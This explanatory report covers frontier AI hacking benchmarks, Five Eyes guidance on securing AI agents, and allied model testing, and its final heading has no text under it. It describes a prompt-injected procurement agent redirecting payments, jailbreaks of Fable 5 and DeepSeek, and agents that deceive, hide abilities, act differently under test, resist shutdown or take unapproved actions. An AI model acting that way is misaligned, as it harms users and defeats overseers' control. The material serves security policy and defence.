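Two months later, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found no public test of flaw-finding still hard enough to tell the best models apart, so it looked at how many flaws organisations were reporting. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws reported was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262 per cent above in May.

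The companies had also begun to spend far more on the search, which may explain much of this apparently huge effect. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. AISLE, a security start-up, claimed that even some small models that anyone can download could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

Results vary widely between individual programs. RUSI, a British defence think tank, notes that Mythos Preview reportedly helped find 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, where an earlier Claude model had found 22. But 14 of those 22 were high-severity, and nobody had disclosed the severity of the 271, so the totals are hard to compare. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited data-transfer tool, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools,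 several of which had already searched the code.

The most likely explanation is that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and that few programs had been searched as thoroughly as curl. Epoch AI concluded that the new model's advantage was mostly that it had a lower rate of false alarms and was better at distinguishing serious flaws from minor ones. This still matters because people have to check the reports, and false alarms waste their time.

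### Exploiting flaws

Exploitation is easier to measure, because an exploit either works or it doesn't. The ExploitBench test gives a model descriptions of 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model has to build an exploit for each with the normal protections switched on, and it scores more points the more control it gains. Another test, ExploitGym, uses 898 flaws in V8, in the core of the Linux operating system and in other programs. It switches the protections off but gives credit only if the model can run arbitrary code.

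Epoch AI combined these and about a dozen other tests into a single index. Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some commentators had rated the two as equal, partly because they relied on results from an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

Later models have gone further. OpenAI reported a perfect score on ExploitBench for its GPT-6 Astra. Because the model's training data might have included the answers, the company built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days during the test.

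Ordinary products are harder to break than these scores suggest. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on current software and hardware, with no planted flaws or set route to follow. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63 per cent on the easy tasks and 30 per cent on the medium ones, up from 14 and 15 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large gain in one generation, but GPT-6 Astra still failed at most of the medium tasks.

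### Running a whole operation

Britain's AI institute, AISI, runs the most informative public tests of complete attacks. It starts with "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model had a 73 per cent success rate on expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. But each puzzle tests only one skill, so AISI also builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which the model must plan and carry out an attack alone.

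| Range | What the model has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Take over a small, weakly defended company network in 32 steps, about 20 hours' work for a person | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and 6 of 10 with a newer version in May. GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Attack a network that includes industrial control equipment | Mythos Preview: not solved in April, 3 of 10 with the newer version |
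| Zero Energy | Break into a company network with stronger security and no planted route | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12. GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

The April and May results came from versions of the same model, and AISI pointed out that a developer can make a notable jump in ability without releasing anything new. Anthropic's models are not the only ones with this skill. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy.

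AISI published the Zero Energy results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's NCSC reviewed the design. AISI had expected the range to stay unsolved for much longer.

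GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. The institute said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", the highest cyber-risk category in OpenAI's safety framework.

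Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes important limits of the test. AISI ran the models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. A configuration error gave them more access at the start than the designers intended, roughly as if an intruder already had a foothold. The network was smaller than most companies' networks, with no real users and no security team watching it. But AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model that passes every time may be capable of much more.

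Zero Energy's lack of a security team is its most important limitation as a guide to state hacking. A model can pass the test even if its activity would be easy to detect, but an operation like Volt Typhoon's depends on staying hidden for years. The test is a better guide to quick data thefts, where the hackers may not care if the victim notices afterwards.

At least one incident suggests that these abilities carry over to real networks. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI was still investigating how its own tools had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The hack was an accident on the AI developer's part, and no government directed it.

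### What the agencies think, and whether hackers use Chinese models

Official assessments are consistent with the test results. In an assessment of the period to 2027, Britain's NCSC judged it "highly likely" that AI tools would give more states and other groups the means to break into networks. In June 2026 the Five Eyes cyber agencies warned that assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date within months, according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argued that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

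Here too, the agencies agree partly because they share sources. For example, *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, predicts that attackers will exploit newly found flaws faster and at greater scale, but its account of Mythos Preview comes partly from Anthropic. The British centre's judgement is better founded because it helped to design the ranges. All of the agencies are also judging what hackers could do, not counting attacks.

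US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November 2026, after President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks and that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead. The Reuters story, published by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mentions no victim, model or date. Two weeks later, Inquisitr reported that China-linked hackers had probably used an AI tool called Artex against American agencies. But Chinese hackers can also use American models, as GTG-1002 did.

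Even so, Bessent's claim is plausible. Anthropic caught GTG-1002 because the hackers were using its service, and it could then ban their accounts. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them privately. The developers cannot see what those users do, and users can remove the safeguards.

In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models, including Chinese ones, trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025. That same month the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of a Chinese model, Kimi K3 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

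AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dated 8 December, found that the next version of Kimi performed about as well on three new ranges as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Neither model completed the institute's hardest range. Kimi's Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, released the new version's weights in November. Within about five months, a hacking group could therefore run a model close to the best public American model of June on its own computers, without a company monitoring its use.

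### Attack against defence

The argument that attackers gain most from AI starts with an old problem, which is that a defender has to deal with every serious flaw while an intruder needs only one way in. If an attempt costs a couple of hundred dollars, a state can try thousands of networks and ignore the failures. GTG-1002 succeeded against only a handful of its roughly 30 targets, which was apparently enough to make the campaign worthwhile.

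Patching software flaws takes much longer than finding them. The software's maker has to confirm a flaw, write a fix and check that it breaks nothing else. Then each customer has to install it, and a hospital or power company may need to shut equipment down to do so. Meanwhile, the published fix shows hackers where the flaw is.

A company that installs a fix 30 days after its release is exposed for nine days if hackers need three weeks to build an exploit from the fix. If a model can build one in a day, the company is exposed for 29 days. ExploitBench measures the ability to build exploits for known flaws, which is where Epoch AI found the clearest jump.

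Defenders have advantages too, because they can search their own source code, which outsiders often cannot see, and fix a flaw before anyone else learns of it. Palo Alto Networks, a security company in Project Glasswing, claimed that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (authorised trial hacking) in under three weeks. Paul Chichester of Britain's NCSC said in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* that the government was finding flaws that would once have taken weeks or months to find. The British government is also exploring how to use frontier models to defend public bodies, as *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes.

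Developers can also give defenders better tools than they give everyone else. Axios reported that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for vetted security staff, answered 95 per cent of requests for advanced security work, compared with 1.5 per cent for the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol. This helps as long as the developer can tell defenders from other customers. The hackers in GTG-1002 got past Anthropic's safeguards for a while by posing as defenders, and hackers who use open-weight models do not have to deceive a developer at all.

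The curl result offers some hope for the long run. If a program has a limited number of flaws that models can find, and its maintainers fix them faster than they add new ones, even a better model will eventually find few. But curl's maintainers are unusually diligent. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Project Glasswing as limited to a few major technology companies, which are among the organisations best able to defend themselves. Customers of these companies benefit only if they install the fixes.

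Many victims of Chinese state hacking do not install security fixes, so the old flaws listed in the allies' October 2026 advisory were still useful to hackers. This makes AI less important in one respect, because hackers who can get in through an old flaw have little need of a new one. It also means these victims will gain least from fixes that AI finds, while models make it easier to attack many of them at once. For the next few years, AI will therefore probably help defenders of well-maintained software and help attackers against organisations that patch slowly, including many of the utilities and phone companies that state hackers prefer to target.

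Epoch AI thinks faster patching will be necessary to prevent a big increase in successful attacks if abilities like those of Mythos Preview become widely available. In its guidance, New Zealand's NCSC puts more weight on general security controls and on detecting and containing intruders across the network. This is sensible advice for organisations that cannot keep up with patches, because monitoring can catch an intruder who used an unreported flaw.

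## What have the Five Eyes agencies advised on AI, and with what force?

The Five Eyes cyber agencies have published at least seven joint documents on AI since November 2023. They advise companies and public bodies on how to build AI systems securely, how to use them and, most recently, how to prepare for hackers who use them. Like their advisories on hacking, this advice is voluntary, but contracts and laws can make parts of it binding. Most of the advice concerns AI security, though the May 2026 guide on AI agents also covers systems that misbehave when no one has attacked them.

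| Date | Subject | Countries signing |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Building AI systems | 18, including all of the Five Eyes |
| January 2024 | Using AI systems | All of the Five Eyes, with Australia leading |
| April 2024 | Running AI systems that another company built | All of the Five Eyes |
| May 2025 | Protecting the data that AI learns from | The Five Eyes without Canada |
| December 2025 | AI in industrial equipment | The Five Eyes, Germany and the Netherlands |
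| May 2026 | AI agents | The Five Eyes only |
| June 2026 | Hackers with better AI | The Five Eyes only |

### From building AI to using it

Britain's NCSC led the work on the 2023 guidelines, with CISA as its main partner. The signatories listed in NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security* include every G7 country, as well as Chile, Israel, Nigeria, Singapore and South Korea. China is not among them, although Chinese officials had attended Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park a few weeks earlier.

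The guidelines cover the design, development, deployment and maintenance of AI systems. They are meant to help providers build systems that work as intended, are available when needed and do not reveal sensitive data, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023). Lindy Cameron, then head of the NCSC, had warned that security would be hard to add to AI systems years after companies had built them.

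Most organisations buy AI rather than build it, so the agencies next wrote guidance for users. The January 2024 guide gave general advice. In April 2024 the NSA's new Artificial Intelligence Security Center led work on a more technical guide to running a system developed by another company. The guide was the centre's first publication, and the NSA intended it for defence contractors and the owners of national security systems. CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) lists partners from all five countries.

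The next guide dealt with data. A model learns its behaviour from data, so an attacker who can change the data can change the behaviour without touching the software. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) covers three problems:

- **Supply chain:** a company trains its model on data that someone else collected, and any errors in the data pass into the model and into other models built on it.
- **Poisoning:** an attacker plants false or malicious material in the data.
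- **Drift:** the world changes until it no longer resembles the training data, and the model becomes less accurate. This needs no attacker.

Many of the ten recommended practices are about keeping data intact and traceable. For example, the agencies want organisations to sign each dataset digitally and log every change in a record that nobody can secretly rewrite. They also suggest that buyers ask suppliers to certify that their data and models contain no known compromised data. Because this certification covers only known problems, a supplier could honestly certify a dataset containing poisoned data that nobody has found yet.

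Canada did not sign the data guide. It signed the documents before and after, so its absence probably does not reflect a policy disagreement.

In December 2025 CISA and the Australian agency led work on a guide to AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, dams and traffic signals. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) sets out four principles: operators should understand AI's particular risks, check that they have a good reason to use it, decide who is responsible for it, and keep it under human oversight and make sure it can fail safely.

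Some of the risks in that guide have little to do with hackers. False alarms can distract plant operators, and staff who rely on AI may forget how to run the plant by hand. They would need that skill in a crisis if hackers who already have access, such as Volt Typhoon, disabled the automatic systems.

### The guide to AI agents

The May 2026 guide is the Five Eyes' first specifically about AI agents, according to Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026). Australia's agency led the work, and NSA (2026) said it joined. The FBI signed the earlier guides on development, deployment, data and industrial equipment, but not this one.

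The main advice in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. They should also consider whether a simpler tool would do, or whether the task is worth doing at all.

This advice is hard to reconcile with the guide's opening, where the agencies observe that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence. Many of the recommended controls, such as those for agents that can delete critical records, would also be unnecessary if agents did only low-risk tasks. The agencies probably expect many readers to use agents for riskier work than they recommend.

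They sort the risks into five categories.

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs | A calendar agent can read everyone's meetings, not just those of the person asking |
| Design and configuration | The organisation sets the system up insecurely | A customer-support agent's permissions are checked only at start-up, so a hijacked component can keep using an old approval |
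| Behaviour | An agent acts in ways nobody intended, or an attacker manipulates it | An agent told to keep a system running disables security updates because they require a restart |
| Structural | Faults spread through connected agents and tools | Agents pass vague tasks to one another until the system slows down, then accept each other's invented results |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell why something happened | Several agents together approve a wrong payment, and the logs do not show which one made the mistake |

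The behaviour category covers risks well outside the usual concerns of a cyber agency. The agencies warn that some AI systems have given false information or hidden their abilities, and that an agent might misrepresent what it has done to avoid being shut down. An agent may also behave differently when it appears to be under evaluation.

An agent can also be dangerous when it follows ordinary instructions. In one example, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch on every device and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both. It has permission to delete the logs and does not check whether the insider has the authority to order that.

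The controls are meant to limit what an agent can do and to make its mistakes visible and reversible. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, a set of digital keys that proves which agent is making a request. It should have only the permissions its task requires, and the system should recheck them at every request. Credentials for sensitive actions should expire when the job is done.

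The agencies say that a person should approve actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting logs, and that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. They also want organisations to keep agents in separate environments, be able to undo the agents' changes, and expand their permissions only gradually.

Operators should monitor an agent's reasoning as well as its actions, and look for differences between what it said it would do and what it did. Before deployment, developers should test whether the agent exploits loopholes in its goals. Later tests should check whether it can get around its own safeguards.

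Some of these measures will be hard to apply. The agencies admit that AI agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and that the agents' logs are often too long and repetitive to be useful. They suggest using a second agent to check new tasks against the organisation's policy. But if both agents run on the same model, a deceptive instruction that works on one may well work on the other.

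The agencies also say that gaps in current testing methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate the security of agents reliably. This is the best argument for their strict main advice, because an organisation that cannot establish how an agent will behave can still give it little opportunity to do harm.

### The procurement agent, step by step

In one of the guide's examples, an organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers, and several small mistakes add up to a serious loss.

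1. The organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts so that it can work without interruptions. It reviews these permissions only once, when it first deploys the agent.
2. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs and trust its actions without checking them.
3. An attacker takes over a low-risk tool that the agent uses.
4. The attacker uses the tool to send the agent carefully written requests. The agent then changes contracts and approves payments that the attacker could not have touched directly.
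5. The logs show a trusted agent doing its normal work, so no alert goes off and the organisation takes longer to notice.

Security engineers call this a "confused deputy", a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The term dates from the 1980s and is not specific to AI. Language models make the problem worse because they take instructions in ordinary language and may mistake text in a document for an order.

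Suppose the hijacked tool converts suppliers' invoices into text, and the attacker adds a sentence to an invoice saying that the supplier has a new bank account. Strong identity checks would not stop the payment, because the procurement agent itself sends the request to the bank, using valid keys.

Asking a person to approve the payment might not stop it, because the agent may write the summary that the person reads, and a deceived agent could give a convincing reason for the change. The approver would need to confirm the new account with the supplier separately, such as by phone.

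The most reliable fix is to split the work between two agents. One reads invoices and has no access to payments, while the other can pay only accounts that a person has already confirmed. An attacker who corrupted the reading of an invoice could not then redirect the money. The organisation loses some of the convenience that led it to give the agent so much access, because a person must check each new supplier.

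### The warning of June 2026

The agency heads addressed their statement of 22 June 2026 to company leaders. In the Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), they predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They urged leaders to take five practical actions:

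- Reduce the number of systems that outsiders can reach, and isolate those that do not need a connection.
- Install security fixes faster.
- Deal with old systems that their makers no longer support.
- Limit who can use critical systems, and require strong proof of identity.
- Rehearse the response to a break-in, on the assumption that one will happen.

They also encouraged companies to use AI in their own defence, for example to find flaws earlier and spot unusual activity.

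The prediction is hard to test because the agencies did not define what would happen within months. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* took it to mean that advanced hacking abilities would become widely available to the public within the year. On that reading, the prediction was largely right, because by November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has strong hacking abilities.

Later in 2026, Britain's NCSC made a more specific prediction, warning in *Cyber chief* (2026) that the UK would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. This is consistent with the June statement, since a model may be able to attack a power company long before anyone uses it to do so.

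CyberScoop pointed out that the agencies cited no classified sources or methods for their conclusion, though outside experts had been giving similar warnings for months. The lack of evidence is a weakness. The three-page statement contains no test results, incidents or figures, so a company director cannot tell whether the agencies know something the public does not. Secrecy explains only part of this, because AISI had already published its tests of Mythos Preview, and the agencies could have cited them without revealing any intelligence.

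Industry support does not make up for the missing evidence. *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes executives at Check Point and Absolute Security who shared the agencies' concern, but both companies sell security products and benefit when company leaders take such warnings seriously.

CyberScoop also observed that the advice had largely stayed the same for decades. The agencies had acknowledged that the five actions "are not new". This is a weaker criticism, because old advice can still be right if attackers keep using old weaknesses.

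In late November, *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quoted findings by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on recent incidents in which hackers used AI agents to attack many organisations in quick succession. The attacks took down some services and compromised some systems. The agents exploited no new weaknesses and had only common tools, but they let the hackers attack more quickly, cheaply and persistently.

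The bigger problem with the advice is that it is imprecise. The agencies tell companies to install fixes faster but do not say how fast, so a company that takes 30 days cannot tell whether one week would be enough. Nor does the statement help a hospital decide which of the five actions to pay for first. Company leaders may already know that they should do all five, but lack the money or a reason to choose one over another.

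### How voluntary advice gains force

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe the material in the May 2026 guide as general and accept no liability for losses from relying on it. CISA can issue binding directives to civilian US government agencies, but it did not use this power for any of the joint AI documents.

Contracts are the quickest way to make the advice binding. For example, a health ministry buying an AI agent to schedule appointments could copy the agencies' controls into the contract and require the supplier to give the agent only the permissions it needs. A supplier that ignored this requirement would be in breach of contract, even though the agencies' advice is voluntary.

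The agencies seem to have had buyers in mind. They suggest that organisations consult the guide's design advice when choosing an agent, and the data guide encourages buyers to demand certificates from suppliers. New Zealand's agency, NCSC-NZ, is also helping to make security part of the government's digital procurement from the start, according to its *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026).

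Regulators and courts can also use the advice. If a utility gave an AI agent unrestricted access and then lost its customers' data, a regulator could point to the guide as evidence of what a careful company would have done. But the guide's legal effect depends on national law, and the company could reply that the guide was too general to set a standard.

The third route is through technical standards, and Britain has already taken it. In January 2025 the British government published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, a voluntary set of thirteen principles. The code builds on the NCSC-led guidelines of 2023 and adds advice on disposing of models and data.

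The government intended the code to become an international standard and took it to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), whose members include Chinese companies. ETSI's committee on securing AI turned the code into a technical specification in 2025 and, after national standards bodies approved it, into a full European standard, EN 304 223. The standard sets baseline cyber security requirements for AI models and systems.

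EN 304 223 is also voluntary, but it is easier to enforce through contracts and laws. It breaks the principles into separate requirements that an assessor can check. A buyer in any country can cite its number in a contract instead of negotiating a list of controls, and a government can refer to it in a law. The Five Eyes' May 2026 guide lists both the British code and the ETSI standard as further resources. The standard grew out of the agencies' own earlier advice.

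This route can lead to binding law, as it did with Britain's rules for smart household devices. The government published a voluntary code for these devices in 2018, which became an ETSI specification in 2019 and a European standard in 2020. Since April 2024, British law has required manufacturers to meet three of the code's thirteen guidelines, including a ban on easily guessed default passwords.

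A voluntary code can become law, but this one took more than five years and most of it stayed voluntary. The same process would be slow for AI if the agencies are right that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in months. Detailed requirements for testing a particular kind of model may be outdated before they become law, though general principles such as limiting an agent's permissions will probably last.

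### What the advice leaves out

The agencies explain how to protect an AI system from attackers and how to limit the damage it can do. The most important gap in their advice is the lack of a way to decide whether the system's own aims are safe.

When the NCSC published the 2023 guidelines, it called cyber security an essential pre-condition of AI system safety. That is reasonable, since an attacker who can alter a model can make it dangerous. But an unaltered model may also be dangerous if it learned the wrong aims in training.

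The data guide touches on this problem only in passing. Developers use a process called alignment to make a model's aims match what people intend. The NSA and its partners list alignment among the training processes whose datasets should carry digital signatures. A signature can show that nobody tampered with the data, but not that the training worked.

In the guide to industrial equipment, CISA and its partners define "safety" in yet another way, as physical safety, meaning that the equipment does not injure people or damage property. The definition is sensible for a dam or water plant, but it does not cover the aims of the AI that helps run one.

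The guide to AI agents comes closest to filling the gap, because it openly discusses deception and misaligned goals. But the agencies do not specify how much deception would make a model unfit for use, or what evidence developers should have to provide about their models' aims. Their controls are external, restricting the agent and checking what it does.

This is the practical choice for most readers. A hospital cannot inspect what a model has learned, but it can keep the model away from patients' records. The approach becomes less reliable as models get better at bypassing restrictions. An agent that behaved well only when it detected a test could pass many of the tests the agencies recommend.

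An AI system can cause harm with no attacker involved. Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a minor incident in Australia in which an agent making a gym booking removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the agent could not undo it. The directorate linked the incident to the guide's warnings about misaligned goals. The same kind of mistake could do more harm if an agent had access to a hospital's waiting list.

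In separate advice from July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) called for "strong model alignment" and safety testing alongside the usual security controls. That is closer to AI safety than most of the joint advice. But a company that buys a model usually has to take the developer's word for how well aligned it is.

US agencies have since moved further towards containing the models. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that guidance led by CISA and the NSA in October urged developers to strengthen the closed environments in which they test models, so that the models cannot escape. This guidance is voluntary too. A secure test environment limits what a dangerous model can do during testing, but someone still has to judge whether the model is safe to release. For now, that is mainly up to the developers,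 with help from the AI institutes they allow to test their models.

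## What do the allies share about frontier models, and what is withheld?

Britain's AI institute often tests American frontier models before their release, and it shares methods and some results with its American counterpart. Canada, Australia and New Zealand seem to get much less. This access depends on voluntary deals with the developers, and the UKUSA agreement doesn't guarantee any of it. The US government can override those deals, and in June 2026 it barred all foreigners, including citizens of the other four Five Eyes countries, from two of Anthropic's models for eighteen days.

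### How the institutes test a model before release

AISI and CAISI need the developer's help to measure what a model can do, because a model that refuses to hack looks less capable than it is. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. Experts from other parts of government can join in, and some tests can take place in classified settings. By May 2026 CAISI had finished more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

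OpenAI and Anthropic made the first such agreements in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reports. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. CAISI's public outline of the terms covers testing before and after release, joint research and information-sharing. The outline does not mention sharing anything with foreign governments.

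The two institutes cooperate under a separate April 2024 memorandum, in which the American and British governments agreed to exchange information about models' abilities and risks, run at least one joint test and explore swapping staff. Later that year, the institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. A wider US-UK technology deal in September 2025 also provided for the institutes to cooperate. Washington suspended that deal in December 2025 over trade complaints, but the institutes published joint work again in July 2026.

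The testing of Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, shows how much influence a foreign institute has. AISI could warn the company but had no power to delay the launch. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the US government, AISI and private groups had helped it attack the model's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. AISI partly succeeded. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) reports that within hours AISI had a jailbreak, a way of getting past the safeguards, that worked for single exchanges, and that within days it had extended the jailbreak to longer tasks by an AI agent. Anthropic reported this in the document it issued with the model, and released the model anyway.

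Testers usually access a closed model through the developer and do not hold a copy, so the developer can end their access at any time. Confidentiality terms probably also limit what AISI can share with the Canadian and Australian governments, much as originator control limits what GCHQ can pass on.

### Canada, Australia and New Zealand

Canada opened an AI institute in November 2024, and Australia announced one a year later. Both belong to an international network of institutes that works mainly on shared testing methods. There is little public evidence that either routinely gets American models before release. New Zealand's cyber agency was assessing frontier models in June 2026 to guide its response to security risks, according to interest.co.nz's *'We must act swiftly'*. The agency did not say which models it was assessing or whether it had them before release.

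The three smaller partners therefore have less access to information about frontier models than to signals intelligence, where they receive a great deal of American material by default. If AISI found that a new model could break into power networks, New Zealand could read whatever AISI published, but it would probably need Britain's agreement to share and the developer's consent to see the details AISI withheld.

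### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

Sharing is easier when the model is Chinese and open-weight, because a joint report does not expose an American company's secrets. President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the centre has published several reports.

| Report | Model | Main finding on ability |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | The best American model solved over 20 per cent more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
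| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the best American models |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Similar overall to an American model six months older, and in hacking to one four months older |
| July 2026, with AISI | Kimi K3 | Well behind the best American models at hacking |

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how staff test the model. They download it, run it on servers they control, and check their set-up by reproducing the developer's published scores. They then give the Chinese model and its American rivals the same problems. CAISI keeps some of the problems secret so that no developer can train a model on the answers.

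CAISI combines the scores using item response theory, a method psychologists developed for examinations. The method gives each model an ability θ and each problem a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's chance of solving the problem is 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))). When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

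CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro on a scale where 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. It scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve a problem about 93 per cent of the time if DeepSeek's model solves it half the time. The eight-month gap comes from the closest American match, GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

That gap is an average of very uneven results. In mathematics the Chinese model was almost level with GPT-5.5, scoring 96 or 97 per cent on each of three tests. It scored far below GPT-5.5 on hacking puzzles (32 per cent against 71), translating programs into another programming language (44 against 78) and abstract puzzles (46 against 79). CAISI weighted five subject areas equally, so one abstract-reasoning test determined a fifth of the result. A different mix of subjects could easily have produced a shorter gap. CAISI also estimated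 the hacking score from a sample of the puzzles.

According to DeepSeek's own figures, its model matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI's estimate is more convincing because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and DeepSeek could not have prepared for the secret ones. But outsiders cannot repeat a secret test, so they have to trust the American government on how well its rival's technology performs.

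CAISI's security findings on Chinese models have changed a lot in less than a year. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported in September 2025 that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. With a common jailbreak, the model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for American models. By July 2026, no publicly known attack that CAISI tried could hijack GLM-5.2, and the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests. But it never refused in ten tests that asked it to build exploits without stating a malicious purpose.

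These comparisons favour American models in one way. CAISI tested those models with their developers' filters on, as the public uses them, but ran GLM-5.2 on CAISI's own servers, without any filters Z.ai may add to its online service. CAISI acknowledged that Z.ai's service might give different results. The comparison is fair for someone who downloads the model, which is the case that matters most for state hacking, but it may mislead a company that uses Z.ai's service.

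Politics also affects the reports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs CAISI, presented the first one as proof that "American AI dominates". That report also found DeepSeek more expensive to use than a comparable American model. But in May 2026 CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American rival on five of seven tests. This finding runs against Lutnick's claim, which is some evidence that he does not dictate the results.

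He may have more influence over what CAISI publishes. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, and 7 per cent in English. Its reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 contain no such figures. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked why, and cited press reports that the White House had blocked CAISI from publishing some assessments. He also complained that one head of CAISI lasted four days in April 2026 and the next about three months. Khanna is a political opponent of the administration and relied on the press for his claim about blocked assessments, but anyone can check that the figures are missing. The centre has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

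The assessment of Kimi K3 is the clearest recent example of direct work between the two institutes. They published it on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot AI released the model and four days before the company planned to let people download it. NIST reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it gained full control of the target in none of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in an average of 20.

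The institutes called these results preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only a few tests, and their overall estimate of its hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. Scores on that test also vary with the set-up. GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent in the joint assessment, while CAISI alone had reported 21.4 per cent two weeks earlier. That difference is too small to affect the main conclusion, but it is a reason not to read much into gaps of a few points.

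### The June 2026 order, day by day

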